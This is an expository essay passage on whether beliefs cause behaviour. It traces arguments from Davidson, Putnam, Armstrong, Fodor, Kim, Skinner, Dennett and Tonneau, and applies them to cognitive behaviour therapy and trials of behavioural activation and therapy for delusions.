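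Others objected that causes require laws, and that there is no law about what people do in situations such as being threatened. Davidson replied that anyone can see a rock break a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He held that there must be some law, but that it need not mention rocks or windows. Similarly, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, the law need not mention newspaper pages. The laws behind actions might be neurological, chemical or physical. By 1970 he had concluded that mental events with physical causes or effects are physical events, although no strict law describes them in mental terms.

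### The climber

In 1963 Davidson hoped to state exactly when someone acts for a reason. Ten years later he had given up, partly because of a case he had devised. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and the want so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They cause the movement they would justify, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

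So a reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson came to doubt that anyone could say what the right way is without using the idea of intention, which he had wanted to explain. One suggestion is that the reason must keep guiding the movement. A climber who lets go on purpose could tighten his grip again if he changed his mind, while one who lets go because he has lost his nerve perhaps could not. This suggestion deals with the climber's case, but philosophers have devised harder ones.

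The example counts against Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but it does not support Melden. In it, a belief and a desire unnerve a man and loosen his grip, which they could not do if they were the wrong sort of thing to be causes.

### Pain without pain behaviour

Ryle had admitted that he did not know what to say about pain. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used it as his main example against behaviourism. By the time Putnam published *Brains and Behavior* (1965), few philosophers still claimed that they could translate all talk of pain into talk of behaviour, but many thought that the meaning of the word "pain" guaranteed some connection between pain and behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally wince or cry out.

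Putnam compared "pain" with the name of a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. When researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. If "polio" had meant only the symptoms, they would have contradicted themselves. The word seems to have meant something like "the disease that normally causes these symptoms". Putnam thought that "pain" similarly refers to what normally causes the wincing and groans, and he objected that behaviourists were trying to build a cause out of its effects.

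Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but think it shameful to show it. After long training, they do not wince, sweat or clench their fists. They will say that they are in agony, but in a pleasant, even voice. Because a behaviourist might point to their children, who presumably still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born sharing the adults' language and opinions. Finally he imagined "super-super-spartans", who will not admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. One of them might think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and then remember his family's honour.

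A behaviourist may reply that nobody could tell such a person from someone who really feels nothing. Putnam agreed that nobody could tell by watching behaviour, but said that scientists could examine the brain. He imagined them decoding human brain waves into unspoken thoughts, then finding that the same code turned the super-super-spartans' brain waves into coherent complaints about pain. The scientists might have been mistaken, but Putnam described evidence that would have changed their minds, so the hypothesis is testable in the ordinary way.

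A follower of Ryle could say that the super-spartans are still disposed to scream but stop themselves, as a glass in thick packing is still brittle although it won't break when dropped. Philosophers now call such a disposition *masked*. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* gives the example of a sorcerer who would coat a fragile glass just before something struck it. The reply is fair, but a belief about honour and a wish to live up to it are what mask the scream, so the behaviourist is using mental words again, as Geach and Chisholm had complained. And if a disposition can exist without ever showing itself, we can reasonably ask what makes it true that someone has it.

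Putnam's story is a weaker objection to a dispositional account of belief than to one of pain. It is fairly easy to imagine people whose pain never shows, but much harder to imagine people whose belief that it will rain never affects anything they do, say or plan.

### What makes the glass brittle?

Ryle had written that to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong disagreed. A brittle glass differs from a tough one in its molecular structure, even while both are standing on a shelf. Armstrong thought that, similarly, an angry man who keeps his temper is in some state that would make him shout if he let it. He agreed with Ryle that the meaning of mental words has to do with behaviour, but he defined a mental state as a state of the person that is apt to bring about certain kinds of behaviour. On this definition, mental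 states are causes of behaviour. The definition does not specify what they are made of, but Armstrong expected scientists to find that they were states of the brain.

Ryle had said that supposing such a state would not help anyone predict anything new. This is false of glass, since an engineer who knows why it is brittle can work out how to toughen it. Dispositions can also interfere with each other. Schlosser's example is a man who tends to fall asleep when tired and to become nervous after too much coffee. If both conditions hold, he may stay awake. A pair of if-then statements does not explain this, but we can explain it by supposing that the physical states behind the two tendencies act on each other.

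It is less clear whether the brittleness itself causes the breaking. Armstrong held that it does, because the brittleness of a glass is its molecular structure, described by what that structure does. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that it does not. A biscuit and a wine glass are both brittle but have different structures, so they concluded that brittleness cannot be the same thing as either structure. They took it to be the property of having some structure or other that makes a thing break when struck. On their view, the blow and the particular structure of the glass are enough to break it, so the more general property plays no part in causing the breaking.

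Both sides accept that a lasting state inside the glass helps cause it to break. They disagree about whether "brittle" names that state or the property of having such a state. The same question arises about "belief", but neither answer supports Ryle's view that there is no inner state to mention in the explanation.

### Are sensations and brain processes in different categories?

If mental states are inner causes, brain states are the obvious candidates. Place and Smart, who both began as followers of Ryle, proposed in the 1950s that sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. In 1962 James Cornman objected that this *identity theory* commits a category mistake.

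Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, presents the objection as a dilemma. If x and y are strictly identical, then anything true of one is true of the other:

if x = y, then for every property F, x has F if and only if y has F.

An after-image, such as the patch of colour people see after looking at a bright lamp, can be dim or fading. A brain process can be swift, and it happens at a particular place in the skull, where a surgeon could observe it. If the two are identical, there are dim brain processes and publicly observable after-images. Cornman thought such sentences were meaningless because they apply words from one category to things in another. But if Place and Smart meant something weaker than strict identity, they had to explain how their view differed from the claim that sensations and brain processes always occur together, which even a dualist could accept.

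Smart answered that a man who reports a sensation leaves open what sort of thing it is. When he says that he sees a yellowish-orange after-image, he means roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he is awake, has his eyes open and has an orange in front of him in good light. Smart called this wording *topic-neutral*. What is going on may turn out to be a brain process, and it need not be orange, because the only orange thing this wording mentions is the fruit. Smart identified the brain process with the experience of having an after-image, not with the after-image itself. This is close to Ryle's view that imaging occurs but images are not seen, although Smart used it to defend an identity that Ryle would have rejected.

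The American philosopher Richard Rorty expected endless argument over whether such translations were adequate, and tried something more drastic. He imagined a tribe who blame every illness on a demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, their witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside epileptics and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. A modern doctor would tell them that there are no demons, only germs and hallucinations. She could not prove this, because a witch-doctor could reply that the demons always accompany the germs, but she could argue that an account without demons is simpler and predicts just as much. Rorty thought that sensations might go the same way. What people now call a pain may turn out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres, and people could in principle learn to report the firing instead. The fact that people do not call brain processes dim need not be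 a difficulty for the identity theory, just as it is no difficulty for medicine that germs do not have long noses.

Rorty was right that how people sort words into categories depends on what they know, so discoveries can change it. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam made a related point about the claim that pains are only correlated with brain states. One could equally say that light is only correlated with electromagnetic radiation, but then one would have to explain what light is and why it always accompanies the radiation. These questions do not arise if light is the radiation.

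Still, Rorty defended the identity theory only by allowing that there may be no sensations. He conceded that it would be hugely inconvenient to stop talking about them and that only a "fanatical materialist" would think it worth the trouble. Smart's reply seems better because it accepts that people have pains. Rorty also restricted his argument to sensations, leaving out thoughts such as beliefs. Beliefs can be false, but so can some physical things. The written sentence "It is raining" is a pattern of ink, and it is false on a dry day. So a belief's being false doesn't show that it isn't a brain process, even if it may seem absurd to call a brain process false.

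### Valve lifters and camshafts

The identity theory has another difficulty, which does not depend on categories. If pain simply is the firing of certain human nerve fibres, no creature without those fibres can be in pain. Putnam and Fodor preferred *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. In a note to his paper on the super-spartans, Putnam observes that when we learn that a creature prefers A to B, we do not learn whether its chemistry is based on carbon or silicon. We also do not learn how it will behave until we know its other preferences and beliefs.

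In *Explanations in Psychology*, Fodor divided the explanation of behaviour into two phases. In the first, a psychologist works out which internal states an animal must pass through to behave as it does. She knows these states only by what they do, and many different mechanisms could go through the same series. Fodor borrowed an example from the psychologist J. A. Deutsch, who discussed a machine that could learn. When the machine learned something, a moving arm inside it came to rest, but a relay or any other switch with steady positions would have produced the same behaviour. In the second phase, researchers find out which of the possible mechanisms the animal's nervous system contains.

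Fodor compared this with an engine. The same part can be called a valve lifter, which describes its function, or a camshaft, which identifies the mechanism that performs it. It makes sense to ask what a camshaft consists of, but anything that lifts valves is a valve lifter. Fodor concluded that "A drive is not a neurological state" is true for the same reason as "A valve lifter is not a camshaft". He still took drives to depend on the nervous system, just as lifting valves depends on some mechanism in the engine.

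A state that we identify by its role is not behaviour, because it is inside the animal and helps to produce the behaviour. It is also not physiology, in the sense that someone could trace every electrical and chemical interaction in the animal's brain and still not have said which of them amounts to remembering where the food is. Fodor pointed out that psychologists already classify behaviour itself by function. A rat that has learned to press a bar may use either front paw and press with three grams of force or six, and psychologists count all of these as one response. A rat that has learned to turn right in a maze on foot may also turn right when it has to swim, although it moves differently.

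An inner state of the kind Fodor describes is a hypothetical construct in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, unlike Hull's habit strength. A psychologist who follows Fodor must give up her theory if the animal's nervous system turns out to have no states that could play the roles she has described.

Fodor nevertheless denied that explanations of the first phase are causal. He was using "causal" narrowly, for explanations that trace a mechanism, as when a doctor explains a knee jerk by the reflex arc. The explanation "He left abruptly upon remembering a prior engagement" includes no mechanism. But the remembering is an internal event that helps to bring about the leaving, so it fits the definition of a causal intermediary. Fodor allowed that the explanation might be causal in a broader sense.

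Functionalists also have an answer to Geach and Chisholm, who had complained that every definition of one mental state mentions another. David Lewis showed in 1972 how to define a whole group of states together, with letters standing in for the mental words. Schlosser gives a simplified version for pain:

S is in pain if and only if there are states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that R(x₁, x₂, x₃) and S is in x₁.

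Here R is a causal role. Damage to the body tends to cause x₁, which tends to cause wincing, moaning, x₂ and x₃. x₂ is a desire to be rid of the pain and x₃ is a belief about how to do it, but the definition isn't circular because it does not use the words "desire" and "belief". Schlosser argues that a behaviourist can use the same formula if the x's are the physical states underlying dispositions to behave. That seems correct, but a behaviourist who accepts it has put something in the middle box of the diagram.

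Functionalists define a belief as a state that causes certain behaviour, so the claim that beliefs cause behaviour may seem trivial. But whether anything inside the woman with the umbrella plays the role of a belief about rain is a question of fact. Similarly, it is trivial that the cause of polio causes polio, but it took research to find out whether there was a single cause and what it was.

### What is left for the belief to do?

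Functionalists face an objection because they distinguish the belief from the brain state that plays its role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this objection, known as the *exclusion argument*, for several decades. It runs roughly as follows when applied to the umbrella.

1. When the woman reaches for the umbrella, events in her brain, nerves and muscles are sufficient to move her arm. A physiologist could explain the movement without mentioning anything else.
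2. Her belief that it will rain is not the same thing as any of these physical events or states, since a creature with a different sort of brain could have the same belief.
3. An effect does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a man whom two fatal bullets hit at the same moment.
4. Reaching for an umbrella is not one of these unusual cases.
5. So her belief does not cause her to reach for the umbrella.

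The conclusion is a form of *epiphenomenalism*, the view that mental states have physical causes but no physical effects. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson had reasoned similarly about brittleness.

Kim wanted to show that anyone who denies that beliefs are physical must accept that they do nothing. He himself thought that beliefs have effects, and that it was better to give up step 2 and identify the woman's belief with the state that plays its role in her. Kim and others also challenged Davidson, although he held that each mental event with physical effects is a physical event. They asked whether such an event moves the arm because it is a belief about rain or only because of its physical properties. Davidson's claim that strict laws never use mental terms seems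 to favour the second answer.

Another reply comes from Woodward's account of causation, and it rejects step 3 for cases like this one. If a surgeon altered the woman's brain so that she no longer believed it would rain, although she had heard the same forecast, she would leave the umbrella at home. If he instead made a small change so that a few different cells did the same work and the belief stayed as it was, she would still take the umbrella. Her action depends on whether she has the belief, not on exactly which brain state plays its role. Stephen Yablo had made a similar point in 1992 with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle but would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red explains the pecking better than its being scarlet does.

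Michael Baumgartner found that, on a strict reading, no belief could pass this reply's intervention test. The test requires us to change the belief while other influences on behaviour stay fixed. The brain state is such an influence, and nobody can change the belief while every detail of the brain stays the same. Woodward amended the rule so that we hold fixed only what could vary independently of the belief, which excludes the brain state that plays its role. Temperature needs the same amendment, so the rule makes no special exception for beliefs. Nobody can heat the gas in a sealed can while every molecule goes on moving exactly as before, yet we still say that the rise in temperature burst the can. The amended rule still rules out the drug that wipes a rat's memory and numbs its legs, since its legs could go numb without any loss of memory.

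A supporter of Kim can answer that this shows only that the woman's behaviour *depends* on her belief. For Kim, a cause must actually produce the movement, and he thinks only physical states do that. The disagreement is partly about the word "cause". Dependence is enough for someone who wants to know whether the woman would act differently if she believed something else. But the surgeon is imaginary, and anyone who changes her belief by telling her something also changes the stimulus.

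## Physiology or verbal instruction: the behaviourist dilemma of 1977

Some psychotherapists change people's beliefs, mostly by talking. Two Americans, Albert Ellis and Aaron Beck, developed the best-known methods in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Blackwell and Heidenreich (2021), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy at the Crossroads*, both had trained in psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud, and had become dissatisfied with its assumptions. They came to think that many patients suffer because of what they believe, and that a therapist can help by persuading them to believe something else.

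Suppose a depressed man rings a friend, who does not ring back. The man thinks "He's sick of me", his mood sinks, and he stays at home all weekend. Beck called such a thought an *automatic thought*. In his theory it comes from a *core belief*, such as "Nobody could like me", which the man has probably held since childhood. Tonneau (2011), in *Belief Modification in Cognitive Therapy*, draws on a 1995 guide by Judith Beck to describe how the therapist responds. The therapist works from the automatic thought, through what it means to the patient, to the belief behind it. She then thinks of a more realistic belief and leads him towards it by asking questions, weighing points for and against, or suggesting an experiment such as ringing the friend again. In this theory, beliefs are causal intermediaries. The unreturned call activates the core belief, which brings about the low mood and the weekend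 at home.

Behaviour therapists had been treating patients without any such theory. Joseph Wolpe, who treated phobias, explained his patients' recoveries by conditioning or by processes in the nervous system. Beck, in a passage that Blackwell and Heidenreich quote, called this the most striking theoretical difference between the two schools, since his own school explained recovery by "changes in attitudes or modes of thinking". Some behaviour therapists moved towards Beck's view, among them Michael Mahoney, who published *Cognition and Behavior Modification* in 1974. *A Historical and Theoretical Review of Cognitive Behavioral Therapies* puts Mahoney and several others on a level with Beck and Ellis in the 1970s, based on citation counts.

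Other behaviour therapists rejected any appeal to beliefs. *The Two Disciplines of Behavior Therapy* (O'Donohue and Houts, 1985) described cognitive and traditional behaviour therapists as "often antagonistic", and compared the two groups' research methods and the variables each group put between stimulus and response.

### Two things a belief could be

Howard Rachlin, an American behaviourist, published two pieces in 1977, a review of Mahoney's book and a paper called "Reinforcing and punishing thoughts". Tonneau credits him with recognising that cognitive therapists and many behaviourists both assume that the important causes of an action must be at work just before it. If a patient says that nobody could like him, and nothing in the consulting room explains the remark, someone who assumes this will look for the cause inside the patient. Rachlin preferred to identify a thought with a pattern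 of behaviour extended over time. He later based a theory on the difference between an action's mechanism and its purpose, according to *A Defense Of Modern Behaviorism* (1995), a review of one of his books.

A behaviourist with these views could present the cognitive therapist with a dilemma, both halves of which appear in behaviourist writing. Skinner wrote, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, that cognitive psychologists no longer observe the mental processes they talk about, and can confirm them only by inferring them from behaviour or by observing the nervous system. Verplanck (1962) had treated the thoughts of people solving problems as verbal responses. One kind, the "self-administered instruction", served as a signal for further behaviour. The full argument might go as follows, though this is a reconstruction and not Rachlin's own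 wording.

1. A therapist says that she changed a patient's belief and that this changed what he did. "Belief" must then refer to something she changed.
2. She spoke to him, and her words had effects in his body, chiefly in his brain.
3. Nothing else came between her words and his later behaviour, unless he has a non-physical mind.
4. Nobody has a non-physical mind.
5. So "belief" refers either to what happened in his body or to the words.
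6. If it refers to what happened in his body, her explanation is a piece of physiology, and she has no physiological evidence for it.
7. If it refers to the words, her explanation is about verbal instruction. The words are a stimulus, so they do not come between the stimulus and the response.
8. So a cognitive explanation has no subject matter of its own.

Cognitive therapists can accept step 4. Moore says radical behaviourists see mentalism as explaining behaviour by phenomena in an "extra-behavioral dimension", but Beck's theory does not need such a dimension. The problem is in step 6. A state can be in the body without physiology being the only useful way to describe it, as the functionalists had pointed out. Mendel inferred from his pea plants that parents pass on hereditary factors, decades before anyone knew what the factors were made of. His evidence was the proportion of tall plants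 to short ones, so he did not need chemical evidence. A therapist's evidence can likewise be what patients say and do, provided her theory predicts something we would not expect from her instructions alone.

Step 7 has a different problem. Two patients may hear the same argument from the same therapist, and one may be convinced while the other only nods politely. A behaviourist can say that they have different histories, and that perhaps only one of them has learned that doctors' advice tends to be worth taking. That may well be true, but a therapist who finds out which patient was convinced can make a fair guess about who will ring his friend, without knowing either man's history.

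### The imaginary drink

With images, the therapist's instruction is easier to confuse with what she hopes to produce, because she asks for the image directly. Crits-Christoph and Singer (1981), in *Imagery in Cognitive-Behavior Therapy*, describe *covert sensitization*, a method the psychologist Joseph Cautela introduced in the 1960s. A problem drinker imagines that he is about to take a drink, then that he vomits as he puts it to his mouth. The therapist hopes he will come to find real drink repellent. In another of Cautela's methods, the drinker imagines that he is about to drink, then that his new car is a wreck. Cautela derived these methods from principles of reward and punishment, but used imaginary punishments instead of real ones.

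The therapist can only tell the drinker to form an image; she cannot put one into his head. *Behavior Therapy for Adults*, a handbook chapter, explains that behaviour therapists tried to give operational definitions, which define a thing by procedures and measurements, even for images "the patient is instructed to produce". But if an image is just whatever the drinker does when instructed, we can't ask whether the image or the instruction helped him, since nobody could change one and keep the other.

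We can ask if we define them separately. Suppose that a researcher studies four groups of heavy drinkers and counts how many drinks each person has in the following week. These numbers are invented:

| Average drinks in the week | Pictured being sick | Did not picture being sick |
|---|---:|---:|
| Told to picture it | 12 | 28 |
| Not told to picture it | 14 | 30 |

In both rows, people who pictured being sick had 16 fewer drinks than people who did not. Among people with the same imagery, the instruction made a difference of only two drinks. These results would suggest that the instruction works mainly by getting people to form the image. If the top row had instead been 12 and 12, and the bottom row 30 and 30, the image would have made no difference, and the instruction would have accounted for the whole difference in drinking.

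A trial that compares treated drinkers with untreated ones cannot distinguish these possibilities. If all the treated drinkers form the image and none of the untreated ones do, the result is 12 drinks against 30 in either case. The actual evidence about covert sensitization was weaker than such a trial would provide. Crits-Christoph and Singer report relative success with alcoholism, smoking, compulsive behaviour and sexual deviations, but most of the research on Cautela's imaginary rewards and punishments consisted of case reports.

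The other two cells are hard to fill. A researcher could tell drinkers to picture being sick while they follow a moving pattern on a screen. The pattern might prevent the image, but it might also distract them from the instruction. Or she could compare drinkers who formed the image with those who did not. Ralph Elkins did something similar in 1980, and reported that alcoholics who came to feel real nausea at the thought of drink stayed sober longer than others who had had the treatment. The instruction cannot explain that difference, because both groups had received it. But Elkins could not decide who would feel sick, and the patients who did may also have been the ones who most wanted to stop drinking. Nausea is physiological, as a behaviourist will point out, but if picturing the vomit brought it on, the image was still one of the causes.

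Other experiments varied what people imagined. In a 1978 study that Crits-Christoph and Singer describe, Grayson and Borkovec treated students who were afraid of public speaking. The students imagined a frightening scene and then imagined themselves either coping calmly, being anxious and incompetent, or avoiding the situation. Afterwards, those who had imagined coping calmly rated the scenes as less frightening. Treatment lasted only one session. The groups also differed in their instructions as well as their images, so the result is consistent with either half of the dilemma.

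Wolpe's own method, *systematic desensitization*, also used images. A patient who feared dogs would relax deeply and imagine a series of scenes, starting with the least frightening. The method worked, and researchers who studied why found that patients could improve without the relaxation or the careful ordering of scenes. Wilkins concluded in 1971 that the imagery was the important ingredient. Kazdin and Wilcoxon argued in 1976 that nobody had ruled out the patients' expectation of getting better. If they were right, the images may have done nothing, but this would not support the dilemma well, since an expectation of getting better is a belief.

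### Skipping the middle link

Skinner had a more general argument, which allows that there may be a real state between stimulus and response. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a causal chain with three links. An experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If thirst depends on deprivation, and drinking depends on thirst, then drinking depends on deprivation. With D for deprivation, T for thirst and B for the amount the animal drinks, the reasoning is:

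T = f(D) and B = g(T), so B = g(f(D)).

The experimenter can measure D and B and find how they are related without measuring T. To control the animal's drinking, she also has to go back to the first link, because she makes the animal thirsty by withholding water. Skinner concluded that psychologists could save themselves trouble by leaving out the second link. He denied that inner states are relevant to predicting and controlling behaviour, not that they exist.

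Skinner also objected to explanations that stop at the second link. In *Behaviorism at fifty* (1984), he called feelings and expectations "mental way stations" and said that they lead to "unfinished causal accounts". If we say that the man stayed at home because he expected to be unwelcome, we still haven't explained why he expected this. The complaint is reasonable, but an account that starts with deprivation is unfinished in the same way, since we can ask why the animal had no water. An account can leave out earlier causes and still be correct about the ones it includes.

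In 1977 Skinner discussed a British politician who had said that young men mug people because they are frustrated. Skinner suggested that they might be frustrated because they had no jobs. He then asked whether unemployment causes frustration, which causes theft, or whether someone who cannot earn money is simply more likely to steal it and may also feel frustrated. The chain argument gives no reason to think that the frustration merely accompanies the theft. To find out, we would have to relieve the young men's frustration without giving them work or money, and see whether they stole less.

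Skinner thought that cognitive psychologists generally take something from the environment and invent a copy of it inside the person. He pointed out that Pavlov associated the bell with food, by presenting one after the other, although people say that the dog "associates" them. The dog merely salivates when it hears the bell. Skinner also asked whether someone who learns his way around a district makes an inner map and follows that, or just follows the district. He added that if the person has to learn to follow the map, he may need a map of the map.

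Skinner was right that "the dog associates them" can be an empty redescription of what Pavlov did. But a trained dog salivates when the bell rings and a dog that has never heard it before a meal does not, even if Pavlov is no longer there. Skinner accepted that training changes an animal, and left it to physiologists to say how. A cognitive psychologist also wants to know what the change enables the animal to do, such as whether it can take a new short cut across a familiar district. The problem of a map of a map is Ryle's regress again, and it ends in the same way, with a mechanism that uses the map without having to read it.

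The chain argument works best when each link has one cause and one effect, but thirst has several of each. In 1959 the American psychologist Neal Miller pointed out that an experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can measure the result by how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water. If her laws don't mention thirst, she needs nine, one for each pairing of a treatment with a measure. If they do, she needs six, three for what makes a rat thirsty and three for what a thirsty rat does. With ten treatments and ten measures, she needs 100 laws without the concept of thirst and 20 with it.

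The idea that one state lies behind all nine connections can turn out to be false, even if "thirst" is only a convenient intervening variable. If the idea is true, and a rat drinks more after salt than after dry food, then it should also press the bar faster and tolerate more quinine after salt. If the measures disagree, more than one state must be at work. An experimenter who has skipped the middle link has no reason to check whether they agree.

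### Phosphorus and the mugger

Carl Hempel, a German-American philosopher of science, discussed Skinner's chain argument in a 1958 paper as one version of what he called the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists introduce terms such as "electron" to connect one observation with another. If the terms succeed, we can state the connection directly without them, and if they fail, we have no use for them, so they are unnecessary either way.

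Hempel accepted that logicians can often rewrite a theory so that it mentions only observable things and still yields the same deductions about them, but he thought something would be lost. One of his examples is white phosphorus, which smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30 degrees Celsius. A chemist who notices the smell and finds that a lump dissolves in turpentine may infer that it is phosphorus, and so keep it away from the stove. Her inference is a reasonable guess rather than a deduction, since something else might smell and dissolve in the same way. She uses it to predict that the lump will catch fire at a low temperature, which she has not yet seen it do.

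Beliefs can support guesses of the same kind. Suppose a woman tapes up the gaps around her door and complains to the council about fumes. We may infer that she thinks her neighbours are gassing her, and predict that she will want to sleep somewhere else. Skinner could reply that these things often go together, and that we can record this without mentioning beliefs. But we would also expect her to buy a gas detector if the local shop began to stock them, even if nobody had recorded such a case before.

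Daniel Dennett's "Skinner Skinned" (1978) makes the related objection that Skinner could not describe the stimulus without mentioning beliefs. Dennett imagines that a mugger demands his wallet. He hands it over, although he has never been robbed before and so cannot have been rewarded for giving his wallet to a robber. Skinner would have to say that the situation resembles others in which Dennett has learned what to do, and Dennett asks in what respect. A man with a gun, a woman with a bomb and a letter from a blackmailer do not look alike, yet people respond to them in much the same way. The cases share the victim's belief that something bad will happen if he refuses.

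A behaviourist might answer that Dennett has heard about muggers from other people. Skinner allowed for this kind of learning and called the resulting behaviour rule-governed. In his example, someone who goes to a drinking fountain for the first time may be following directions. But nobody had told Dennett what to do about this particular man. To apply advice such as "give robbers what they want", he has to recognise that the man is a robber, so the explanation again depends on what he believes. Dennett agreed with Skinner that an explanation that mentions beliefs takes the person's intelligence for granted, and that psychologists must eventually explain that intelligence too. But he thought Skinner was wrong to suppose that explaining it would show that there had been no beliefs.

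Therapists had a similar dispute. O'Donohue and Houts list a 1978 paper in which Ledwidge asked whether cognitive behaviour modification was "a step in the wrong direction". Mahoney and Kazdin replied in 1979 with a paper whose title mentioned "misconceptions and premature evacuation". They evidently thought the critics had misunderstood the approach and were abandoning it too soon. Skinner's supporters could still say that therapists were changing the patient's surroundings, whatever the therapists thought about beliefs. Skinner himself wrote, "Behavior modification is environment modification" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21*). In a sense this is true even of Beck's therapy, because a therapist's arguments are part of the patient's environment.

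### Saying and believing

A behaviourist who wants a link between the therapist's words and the patient's behaviour could turn to Verplanck's self-administered instructions. On this account, the depressed man's belief is a sentence he says silently to himself, "Nobody could like me", and the sentence acts as a stimulus that keeps him at home. Saying it is behaviour, even though other people cannot hear it, so the behaviourist needs no new kind of entity.

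Tonneau, himself a behaviour analyst, argues that this cannot be right. The man might say "Nobody could like me", "I'm impossible to like", or the equivalent in Portuguese. These different utterances express one belief, so the belief cannot be the same thing as any of them. Beck's therapist is interested in what they have in common, and would not count it a success if the man merely changed his wording. Some behaviourists have said that the belief is the whole class of such utterances, but then we need to know which utterances belong to the class. They do not sound alike but seem to share a meaning, which is what the behaviourist was trying to explain.

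Tonneau also thinks that reward and punishment are the wrong model for how beliefs change. A food pellet strengthens whatever the rat has just done, whether or not the pellet has anything to do with the response. But what a therapist says to change a belief has to bear the right logical relation to it. If a woman thinks that her neighbours are pumping gas through the wall, it is relevant to tell her that there is a garden between the two houses, but not that her hair looks nice. If she gives up the belief, many other things change with it. She may take the tape off the door, stop writing to the council and greet the neighbours in the street, although nobody has rewarded her for any of this.

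These arguments damage the second half of the dilemma, since a belief is neither the therapist's sentence nor the patient's. Instead of concluding that it must be an inner state, Tonneau suggests that a belief consists of things the person has met in the past. His example is CE, a patient whom Chadwick and colleagues described in 1994, who believed that her neighbours spied on her and pumped poisonous gas through the wall of her house. On his view, her belief is made up of the gas, boilers, illness, walls and neighbours she had come across at various times. She differs from other people in that she does not react to the gaps in time between these encounters.

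Tonneau's proposal is an ingenious way to keep beliefs out of the head, but it is hard to see how it can work. Someone who believes that CE is gassing her neighbours has met the same sorts of things but has a different belief. The parts of a belief must therefore be arranged in some way, and nothing in the past events seems to determine how. CE's sister might have met the same gas, walls and neighbours without believing anything odd. Tonneau adds that past events make up a belief only if they influence behaviour, and admits that nobody knows in detail how a therapist's words activate or alter them. Presumably something in CE's brain is part of the answer.

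### Treating depression and delusions

In principle, therapists can test whether changing beliefs helps by leaving that part out of the therapy. Neil Jacobson and colleagues did this in 1996, when they randomly assigned about 150 depressed outpatients to one of three treatments. One group received only *behavioural activation*, in which the therapist helps the patient plan and do things that are likely to be rewarding. A second group also learned to question their automatic thoughts. The third received Beck's full treatment, including work on core beliefs. The full treatment did no better than behavioural activation alone.

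Results like this are poor evidence that beliefs do not cause depression, although some clinicians took them to mean that therapists need not challenge beliefs, which may be good advice. A man who thinks nobody could like him gets evidence against that belief when he accepts an invitation and finds that people are glad to see him, even if his therapist never mentioned it. Jacobson's group found that behavioural activation reduced negative thinking about as much as the full treatment did. The activities may have helped by changing beliefs, or they may have lifted the patients' mood first, with the gloomy thoughts fading afterwards. Tonneau similarly says that the behavioural part may have produced the improvement first, leaving nothing for the cognitive part to add.

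Equal results are also common when researchers compare therapies. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, pooled comparisons from six journals and found that the differences between treatments clustered around zero. The treatments were based on various theories of what was wrong with the patients. If therapies tend to have similar results whatever theory they are based on, we learn little from one more equal result about which theory is true.

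A therapist may also need to change some belief before the patient will do anything. A man who is certain that a party will be dreadful, for example, will probably not go. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* mentions theorists who hold that behaviour always prevails when it conflicts with belief, but replies that behaviour does not occur in isolation and that some revision of belief has to come first.

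More recent work on behavioural activation brings back something like Tolman's expectations. *Components of Behavioral Activation Therapy for Depression Engage Specific Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms*, a pilot study, reports that changes in how much patients enjoyed rewards and looked forward to them followed rules from the theory of reinforcement learning. The simplest such rule is:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation),

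where α is a number between 0 and 1 that says how fast the person learns. If a patient expects to enjoy a walk 2 out of 10, in fact enjoys it 7 out of 10, and has an α of 0.2, his expectation rises to 3. The study also found that patients who responded to the reward-seeking part of the therapy became more inclined to act when there was something to gain. A second effect, to do with unpleasant outcomes, went in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted, so the results need repeating. But if the account is right, even the therapy that leaves beliefs alone works partly by changing what patients expect.

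Tonneau finds better evidence for cognitive methods in the treatment of delusions. He cites three studies in which therapists questioned the delusions of patients with symptoms of schizophrenia. In one, the patients became less convinced of their delusions, in another the delusions weakened and caused less distress, and in the third the patients became less likely to obey voices that gave them orders. All the patients were taking medication, but the therapists did not use behavioural procedures such as rewarding patients for disobeying the voices.

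The study of voices, a randomised trial that Trower and colleagues published in 2004, comes closest to the intervention test. The patients tended to think that their voices were powerful and that they had to obey them, and the therapists questioned these beliefs. Afterwards the voices were about as loud and frequent as before, but the patients thought them less powerful and obeyed them less. If we count the voices as the stimulus, the stimulus stayed the same while the belief and the behaviour changed. But the therapists' words were also a stimulus, and a behaviourist can say that the patients were simply following a new instruction to ignore the voices. A trial could test this with a comparison group whose therapists told patients just as often and as firmly to ignore the voices, but gave them no reason to doubt the voices' power. If the belief matters, those patients should go on obeying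 more than patients who have come to doubt that power.

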